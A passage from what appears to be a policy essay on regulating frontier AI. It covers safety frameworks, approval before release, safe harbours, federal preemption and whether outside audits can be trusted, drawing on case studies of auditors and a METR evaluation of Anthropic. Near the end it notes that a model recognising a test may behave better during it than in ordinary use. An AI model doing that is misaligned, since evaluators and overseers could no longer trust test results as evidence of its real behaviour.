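However, enforcing developers' own safety frameworks may discourage the precise promises that would make the law effective. Suppose two developers release models whose safeguards stop 97% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. One promised in its framework to release nothing that stopped less than 99%, while the other promised "appropriate safeguards". The first has broken the law and the second probably has not, although their models are equally dangerous. A lawyer at the first company would sensibly recommend vaguer wording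 next time, because under SB 53 breaking a precise promise can now lead to a penalty as well as embarrassment.

A developer can also change its promise. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change to its framework, and the reasons for the change, within 30 days. The first developer could lower its limit to 97%, release the model the next day and publish its justification a few weeks later. In the meantime, it could not claim to be meeting the old limit. The change would probably attract criticism, but the state has no obvious ground for objecting to the new limit.

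The AI Act and California's law both let developers write their own frameworks, but the Act is stricter about lax ones. It separately requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk, so a lax framework can itself be evidence of a breach. In California, a developer that faithfully follows a lax framework has mostly complied with the law.

The reply shows that SB 53 is better than voluntary promises, but it does not justify letting developers choose the level of risk. California could narrow the gap without writing its own technical standard. According to Ziosi, the state still has to decide how much detail frameworks must contain, and officials could require each framework to state a measurable threshold and the evidence for it. Companies would still set the thresholds, but they could no longer merely promise "appropriate safeguards".

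### Approval before release

Licensing is the most demanding route. Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration substantial evidence, normally from controlled trials, that the drug works, and must show that it is safe for its intended use. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. Selling it without approval is illegal even if it turns out to be harmless.

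Aircraft approval relies more on written standards. The manufacturer must show that its design meets published requirements, including the one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures. When those requirements do not cover an unusual feature, the Federal Aviation Administration writes special conditions for it. Frontier models would need such conditions constantly, because few settled requirements exist for them. In that respect they are more like new drugs, for which officials and companies have to work out suitable trials case by case. But the Food and Drug Administration's usual target for reviewing a new drug is ten months, and a model would probably be out of date by then.

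A Senate draft in September 2026 seemed to apply a similar approach to AI. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters report, said the negotiators wanted to make companies responsible for designing safe products. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were also debating whether the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. All this came from anonymous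 sources, and the negotiators had published no text.

A power to block is weaker than a requirement for approval. If officials do nothing, a new drug remains illegal, but a model under the Senate draft could go on sale. Suppose tests leave a 30% chance that a model could help a novice make a pathogen. A developer who needed approval would have failed to show that the model was safe. A government that had to justify blocking it might also fail, because the model is more likely than not to be harmless. The result would depend on how much danger the government had to show and how far judges deferred to its experts, which the reported terms did not specify.

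The draft then stalled. In late September, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Republican and Democratic senators leading the committee talks, told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) listed three serious frontier bills in Congress, and the draft was not among them.

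All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they place the burden of proof differently. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval, since a developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release, and models would have to meet government standards. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

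Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. However, developers would have little idea what might prompt an order until the standards existed.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. SB 53 uses similar figures to define a catastrophic risk, where they determine what a developer must assess and disclose. Using them as a condition for government action could do harm, because officials might be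 unable to show that a danger was large enough until it was too late.

### Approval without a statute

The American government has already stopped a release without any of these bills. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that the order nevertheless creates a government benchmark for deciding when a model has become dangerous, which a licensing system would need.

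Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it had to switch off both models for everyone. Five senators describe the episode in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). The department and the company negotiated in private for eighteen days before the controls ended. Meanwhile OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it more widely only after the administration agreed.

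Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary in name only. The centre is a liberal think tank that often criticises the president, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group on the right, reaches much the same view. The administration finished its detailed framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it had not been released. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers and who is allowed to see it.

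The senators accept that the administration's security concerns may have been real when it acted against Anthropic's models. But a developer cannot meet a standard it has not read, and nobody outside the government can tell whether officials apply the same standard to favoured and disfavoured companies. A statute could require officials to publish the test, give reasons for their decisions and defend them before a judge. Courts might also require a statute, because American agencies generally need clear authority from Congress before they make decisions of such economic importance. Blocking a model is most useful before release, because nobody can recall it once thousands of people have downloaded it.

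### The routes compared

| Route | Who writes the requirement | Who must prove what | What a breach triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory standard (US toys) | A standards body, with the legislature's backing | The maker proves that the product passes | The sale is illegal; recall or penalty |
| Presumption of conformity (AI Act, high-risk systems) | Legislators set goals; standards bodies add detail | The firm proves that it followed the standard or met the goals another way; an authority can rebut the presumption | Order to correct, withdraw or recall; fine |
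| Code of Practice (AI Act, models with systemic risk) | Independent experts; developers set their own risk tiers | The developer proves that it meets the Act, with the Code as evidence | Nothing for breaking the Code alone; restriction, withdrawal or fine for breaking the Act |
| Published framework (SB 53, RAISE Act) | The developer | The state proves that the developer broke its framework or misled the public | Civil penalty |
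| Power to block (Senate draft) | Undecided | The developer may have to prove reasonable steps; the government justifies blocking | Blocked release, which the developer can challenge in court |
| Approval before release (US medicines) | The legislature and the regulator | The maker proves that the product is safe and works | Sale without approval is illegal |

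## What can a government offer in return for compliance?

A government that cannot or would rather not compel firms to follow a standard can reward them for following it. It can shield compliant firms from lawsuits, buy only from them, or exempt them from other laws. These rewards are appealing partly because they require little public money, but the government gives up some of its own or its citizens' power to act against the firm later.

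### Shields against lawsuits

Suppose a job applicant with a speech impairment sues the maker of hiring software that follows a recognised standard. Without a special rule, most American courts would treat compliance as evidence that the maker took reasonable care, but a jury could still find that it had not. A legislature can give compliance more weight.

Under a rebuttable presumption, the court starts by assuming that the maker took reasonable care. The applicant can still win by showing, for instance, that the software wrongly rejects 45% of qualified people with speech impairments and that the maker never checked. An affirmative defence defeats the claim even if the applicant proves everything she alleges, but the maker has to raise the defence and prove that it qualifies. A safe harbour is any rule that protects a firm from liability or penalties because it met a named standard, and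 legislators often write one as an affirmative defence. If the protection is complete, a maker that proves it complied is not liable, despite the 45% error rate.

Since 2018, Ohio has given firms sued over a data breach an affirmative defence to some claims if their cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the one NIST publishes.

Texas applied a version of the idea to AI in a law that took effect in January 2026. The law prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, encourage self-harm or do certain other kinds of damage. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the firm cannot cure. Substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework protects a firm from liability only if the firm also discovers the violation through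 its own internal review. A firm that learns of the violation from users or from adversarial testing is protected even if it does not follow a framework.

The Texas defence protects a company only from the state's penalties under that law, so an injured person can still sue under ordinary negligence or discrimination law. The defence also fits the law's prohibitions poorly, because a company will seldom discover through an internal review that it had intended to discriminate.

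Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI was more generous. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and presumed they had done so if they kept the documentation and carried out the assessments it prescribed. It also gave an affirmative defence to a firm that found and cured a violation while following NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. These protections never took effect, because legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026 and then replaced it in May 2026. The new law is narrower, relies on notices and explanations to consumers, and is due to take effect in January 2027. A company that adopted NIST's framework to earn Colorado's protection may still manage its AI better as a result, but it will no longer get that protection.

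### What a shield does to incentives

The economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell described the trade-off between liability and regulation in 1984. A firm usually knows its own product better than a regulator does, and liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge. But liability works badly if the firm could not pay for the harm it might cause, or if its victims would probably never sue. Regulation works in those cases, though only for precautions that the regulator knows about. Shavell concluded that society often needs both.

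Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year. But courts can take no more from the developer than it has, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. A precaution that costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of harm would reduce the expected harm by $250 million a year, but the developer's expected loss by only $25 million. A developer that thinks only about lawsuits will not pay for the precaution, so a standard must require it.

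The developer's engineers know of a further precaution that the standard does not mention. It costs $5 million and cuts the remaining chance of catastrophe from 0.25% to 0.15%. This reduces expected harm to society by $100 million and the developer's expected liability by $10 million, so the developer has reason to buy it without being told to. Under a full safe harbour, a developer that had met the standard would owe nothing after a catastrophe. It would then have no financial reason to spend the $5 million, and society would lose a net $95 million a year.

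| Precaution | Yearly cost | Saving to society | Saving to developer under ordinary liability | Saving to developer with a full safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the standard | $100 million | $250 million | $25 million | $50 million |
| Outside the standard | $5 million | $100 million | $10 million | $0 |

The safe harbour also fails as an incentive. If the standard is voluntary, meeting it would save the developer its whole expected liability of $50 million but cost $100 million. Relief from liability can't persuade a firm to spend more on safety than it expects to lose through liability, and for catastrophic harms that expected loss is far too small. Safe harbours are better suited to firms that could pay for the damage they do. A maker of hiring software that expects to lose $500,000 a year in court would spend $200,000 on a management system that removed that risk. But ordinary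 liability already gives such a firm good reasons to be careful, so safe harbours benefit the public most where lawsuits are erratic or very expensive to defend.

A presumption can avoid much of the damage if claimants can rebut it by proving that the developer knew of a cheap precaution and skipped it. A developer that skips the $5 million precaution then has a 0.25% chance of losing $10 billion, an expected loss of $25 million, while one that takes it keeps the presumption and expects to pay nothing. Even if claimants could prove the omission only one time in four, the expected loss from skipping it would be $6.25 million, still more than the precaution costs. This works only if the developer's records show what its engineers knew and the court can make the developer hand them over.

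Ordinary liability is also less reliable than these figures assume. The obstacles Kaminski lists, including opaque systems and expensive experts, apply to claims against AI developers generally. If victims would win only 40% of the time, the extra precaution would save the developer only $4 million, so the developer would not take it, with or without a safe harbour. This slightly weakens the case against shields, but it is a stronger reason to add the precaution to the standard as soon as regulators learn of it.

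### SB 813 and regulatory markets

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers. Each applicant would have had to submit a plan for judging whether a developer had reduced risks to an acceptable level. Certification would have been voluntary. Under an amended version, a developer sued for personal injury or property damage would have received a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if one of these organisations had certified its AI. The bill stalled in a state senate committee and did not become law.

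SB 813 drew on a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark for a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. AI companies must hire one of these regulators, and the regulators compete by finding cheaper or better methods. The government supervises the regulators and can withdraw a licence if the outcomes are poor. For example, if the target were less than a 0.01% chance per year that a model helps cause an outbreak, one regulator might mainly test the model with novices while another might mainly monitor its users.

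Governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models and to update their rules in time. A private regulator could do both faster. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, a non-profit that supported SB 813, argues that trying to write perfect rules and keep them fixed will not work.

Hadfield and Clark's market for regulators needs an outcome that the government can measure. For hiring software, officials could compare the error rates of products certified by different regulators and drop the regulators with the worst results. They can't do this for catastrophes that have never happened. Until a disaster occurred, a lax regulator would have the same perfect record as a strict one, and developers would have good reason to hire the lax one because it would require less of them. The market is therefore most promising for common harms, although its supporters have aimed it mainly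 at rare ones.

### Selling to the government

A government can impose a standard on its suppliers without imposing it on anyone else. The American military does this through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which it began phasing into contracts in November 2025. A supplier that handles sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements published by NIST. Contractors had promised to meet these requirements since 2017, but the Pentagon mostly took their word for it. They must now have an assessment on record before winning a contract, and much of the work requires an assessment by an accredited outsider. A contractor that lies about its compliance can owe the government three times the resulting loss.

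Governments can use the same method for AI. In its defence act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and build it into its contract rules. A White House memo of December 2025 tells civilian agencies to require that the large language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. A government can therefore use its purchasing power to enforce political preferences as well as security standards, and a new administration can rewrite the terms without asking Congress.

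How much a contract can achieve depends on its value to the supplier. If meeting a standard costs $1 million a year, a supplier that makes $8 million a year from government work will comply, while one that makes $500,000 will leave. A frontier developer with a huge consumer business might also leave, or might sell the government a separate, more secure version without changing what it sells to everyone else. Procurement is therefore a good way to protect the government's own systems, but a much weaker way to protect the public from products the government does not buy.

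### Counting one regime towards another

Companies often face several laws that ask for nearly the same thing. A legislature can count compliance with one as compliance with another, which saves money without lowering the standard if the two are equivalent. Under the AI Act, a bank that follows the EU's financial rules on internal governance has already met most of its duty to run a quality management system. It must still manage the risks of its AI, monitor the system in use and report serious incidents, because the financial rules were not written for those tasks. California's SB 53 allows state officials to accept federal incident reporting in place of the state's own if the federal rules are about as strict or stricter.

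Preemption gives companies much more. It displaces state law altogether, so a company no longer has to obey the state's rules even if it breaks the federal ones. In Congress, preemption has become the main thing legislators offer AI developers in return for accepting federal duties.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption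 of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call found no distinction in the draft between federalising a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also says that the draft could displace all three laws.

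Obernolte said the draft would promote innovation while protecting Americans from new risks. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that it turned the existing floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called the draft a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". It advised Congress not to pass the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

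The sponsors took some of this advice. Seven weeks later they introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as part of the same project. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers, and those in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below.

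| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
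| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

The verifiers are similar to those in SB 813, but here the largest developers have to hire one. A verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is looser than a fixed limit on risk. For example, a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm would pass if its expected benefits exceeded $10 billion a year.

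SB 813 would have helped certified developers in court, whereas the July bill protects the verifiers. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because few organisations would accept the job if one mistake could cost them $100 billion. But a verifier with this much protection, like a developer with a full safe harbour, has little to lose in court by omitting a cheap extra check. Only the threat of losing its licence would still deter it. Developers get no such immunity, and states keep their generally applicable laws, including those on negligence.

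Developers would also gain protection from improvised orders like the one that shut off Anthropic's models in June, but only if officials cited imminent catastrophic risk as the reason. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed such a risk, but the first order would lapse within 45 days, and later ones would last 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. At a hearing, the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. No federal official could use any other power to restrict a model on that ground.

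### What the July bill would take from the states

The July bill preempts less than the June draft, but its preemption is permanent. States could not impose new substantive obligations on developers for transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set conditions for the AI that their own agencies buy. California could therefore require a safety audit as a condition of buying an AI system, even though it could no longer pass a law requiring developers to undergo one.

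Many safety advocates liked the bill. *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, collects endorsements and leaves out the bill's opponents. In it, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the bill by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praises it for focusing on a handful of companies and leaving the rest alone. Some supporters had reservations. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, for example, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

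A serious problem with the bill's text is that it would free developers from state duties they were already meeting at least a year before the federal duties fell due. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, preemption would apply at once, because the bill sets no later date. Developers would have until 1 January 2028 to publish a federal safety framework and arrange the first audit. The government would have until the end of June 2027 to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and the first assessments would be due a year after it granted a licence, so they might not begin until mid-2028.

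The bill would also leave a gap below the compute threshold. Federal officials could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. But the ban on state laws would cover catastrophic risks from AI models of any size. If developers learned to distil a dangerous model with 10²⁴ FLOP, federal officials could not extend the act's duties to it, and no state could require its maker to publish a safety framework. Only Congress could close this gap, and it has not yet passed a frontier AI law.

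Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption and to the lack of a route for whistleblowers. The June draft had a section on whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July bill lets any member of the public report an incident in confidence, but does not stop a company from firing an employee who does so.

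### A ceiling or a floor?

According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Under the revision, every developer would have to meet the federal requirements, and states could add stricter ones, which the July bill would have prevented. California could, for example, require each safety framework to include a measurable limit on risk.

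The argument for a ceiling is that a developer trains one model for the whole country. If state rules differ, it must either build different versions or follow the strictest rules everywhere, in which case voters in Ohio could be subject to California's rules without having a say in them. The July bill would avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, according to a summary reported by Ripon Advance. Duplicate audits would also be wasteful. If all fifty states required their own annual audit at $2 million each, a developer would spend $100 million a year for largely the same information.

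So far, though, the patchwork of frontier safety laws covers only three states, and New York rewrote part of its law to match California's. Even the hypothetical fifty audits would cost about 3% of a very large developer's AI development budget, which by definition exceeds $3 billion a year. The stronger worry is that one state might pass a badly designed rule that in practice binds everyone. Congress could then preempt that rule, which requires much less foresight than banning in advance every rule that fifty legislatures might write.

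The argument for a floor is that Congress may set its requirements too low or fail to update them. The threshold that officials can only raise shows how easily this could happen. A floor would leave states free to correct such a mistake. In its September letter to the Senate, the coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress not to eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal ones.

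But a floor also removes most of the reward for compliance. Developers would take on federal duties and still be subject to every state's laws, so they would have less reason to support the bill. Obernolte, who has long favoured preemption, would also have less reason to support it. Trahan's revision improves the FRONTIER Act as safety policy, but it probably makes the bill harder to pass.

Two Democrats and a Republican announced the rival SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's revision, in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act relies less on a bargain, since models would have to meet government standards and developers would mainly get permission to release them in return for complying.

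Congress could instead make preemption conditional. The July bill would free developers from state law whether or not they obeyed the federal law, so preemption would give them no reason to comply once the bill had passed. A better bill could exempt a developer from state framework and audit laws only while it held a current, favourable assessment from a licensed verifier. This would give companies the uniform rules they want and a continuing reason to comply. It would also make a verifier's approval extremely valuable, so developers would press verifiers hard to grant it.

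## How is compliance checked, and can the checks be trusted?

Rewards and penalties for compliance depend on someone finding out whether the firm complied. The firm may check itself, hire an outsider, or give government researchers access. Most outside checkers depend on the firm for income or access, and evidence from older industries suggests that this dependence matters a great deal.

### Who checks, and what they can see

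Under the AI Act, the makers of most high-risk systems check their own products. The maker is well placed to do this, since it has the code, the data and the customers' complaints. But it also has the most to lose if it finds a serious fault shortly before launch.

Some products need an assessment from an outside organisation, called a notified body, before they go on sale. Notified bodies are usually private companies, and each is authorised by an EU member state to do this work. The maker normally chooses the notified body and pays its fee. When the product is an AI system, the notified body can examine the technical documentation and the training and test data, and it can run its own tests if the maker's evidence is too weak. It can examine the trained model itself only after other ways of checking have proved insufficient.

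Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Under SB 315, developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and must describe each way the developer fell short (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must also have access to the materials it needs, according to another law firm's briefing, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor's fee may not depend on its findings, and it may have no other financial interest in the developer.

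The law firms disagree about what the auditor will check. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of everything the act requires, while DLA Piper, quoting the text, says the audit covers only the section on safety frameworks. On either reading, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer kept its own promises, however vague. Unlike the verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would not have to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

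Government researchers also test frontier models, often before release. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do this by agreement with developers, and neither can fine a company or stop a launch. CAISI is also small, and Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill that a House committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, its sponsor, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

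Chinese officials have more power, since they can keep most public chatbots off the market. But according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), China's rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems and do much less about catastrophic risk.

| Checker | Who pays | What it can see | What it can do about a failure |
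|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | The maker | Everything | Fix, delay or cancel the product |
| EU notified body | The maker | Documents and data; the trained model as a last resort | Refuse or withdraw a certificate |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | The developer | Materials necessary for the audit | Report it |
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Taxpayers | What developers agree to share | Tell the developer, the government or the public |
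| EU AI Office, for general-purpose models | Taxpayers | What it orders the provider to hand over | Have the model restricted or withdrawn; seek a fine |

### When the polluter chooses the auditor

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year randomised trial of 473 factories, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). About half the factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

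- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund.
- They sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent technicians who took their own readings put the figure at 59%. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Their more honest audits also led the factories they visited to cut air and water pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

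The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. But it shows that a system of qualified auditors with a legal duty to report can fail almost completely when factories hire and pay their own auditors.

Under SB 315, developers still hire and pay their auditors. The fee can't depend on the findings, but an auditor can still have a reason to be lenient, because it wants to keep the contract. For example, an auditor might make a profit of $400,000 a year from one developer and hope to keep the contract for five years. If a critical report would raise its chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, writing one would cost it about $1 million in expected profit. This incentive may be stronger for frontier AI auditors than for auditors in Gujarat, because so few companies train models above 10²⁶ FLOP that each is a large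 share of the market.

### The implants that passed inspection

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to roughly 300,000 women worldwide. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved its quality system. For years PIP filled most of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave staff time to hide the industrial silicone. It never tested the implants or looked at the company's business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually frequent ruptures. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that a notified body such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make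 surprise visits, test products or examine business records. It had to do more only if it had evidence that something might be wrong.

Auditors will always miss some frauds, but PIP's succeeded because the notified body checked whether the company had good procedures on paper and did not check what was in the implants. A firm could conform to EN 18286 on paper in the same way. In response to the scandal, the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples. The AI Act requires notified bodies to periodically audit the systems they certify, but does not require unannounced visits.

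Software is even easier to swap than silicone, so a company could submit one version of its facial recognition system for assessment and sell another. An auditor can catch this by comparing digital fingerprints of the approved files and the files customers are using, provided it can inspect the customers' version without warning.

### A law that most employers could ignore

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of software that screens job applicants. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. If the software selects 40% of men and 28% of women, for example, the summary must report an "impact ratio" of 0.70 for women (28 divided by 40). The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the software.

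For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched 391 employers' websites as a job applicant would, and found audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The compliance rate can't be calculated from these counts, because the law covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. When an employer has posted no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it uses no such software, has read the law narrowly, or is breaking it.

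Employers had good reason to read the law narrowly. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day can count as a separate violation. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.70, by contrast, might lead to a lawsuit, because it is below 0.80, American regulators' rule of thumb for possible discrimination.

The city's enforcement did little to change this calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the city agency had found one. The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according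 to the Comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The city did not know which employers to audit, so better auditors would not have solved this problem. The AI Act handles it somewhat better by requiring providers that claim an exemption from the high-risk category to register. Frontier developers are much easier to find than employers with a screening tool, and the difficulty with them lies in conducting the audit.

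### METR at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It did so because a company that automates its research might develop dangerous capabilities faster than safeguards. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

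Outsiders cannot check this conclusion properly. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The benchmark scores alone gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on choices in the analysis. A safety team that had planned on a year to prepare for the next dangerous capability would have eleven months at the low estimate and about four at the high one. METR settled on a figure near two partly because of evidence that Anthropic removed from the published version.

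Anthropic also controlled some of what METR could investigate. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR disclosed all of this and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

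*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the people it assesses, and only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's published findings suggest that it is more independent than this. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon,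 so no single developer controls all of its access. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. When Anthropic dropped the check on computing power, METR could tell the public but could not make Anthropic keep the check.

Evaluators usually get much less access than METR had this time. For an earlier assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) tested the model through an ordinary programming interface for ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. Even generous access may not be enough. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than in ordinary use.

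### Why firms keep evidence secret

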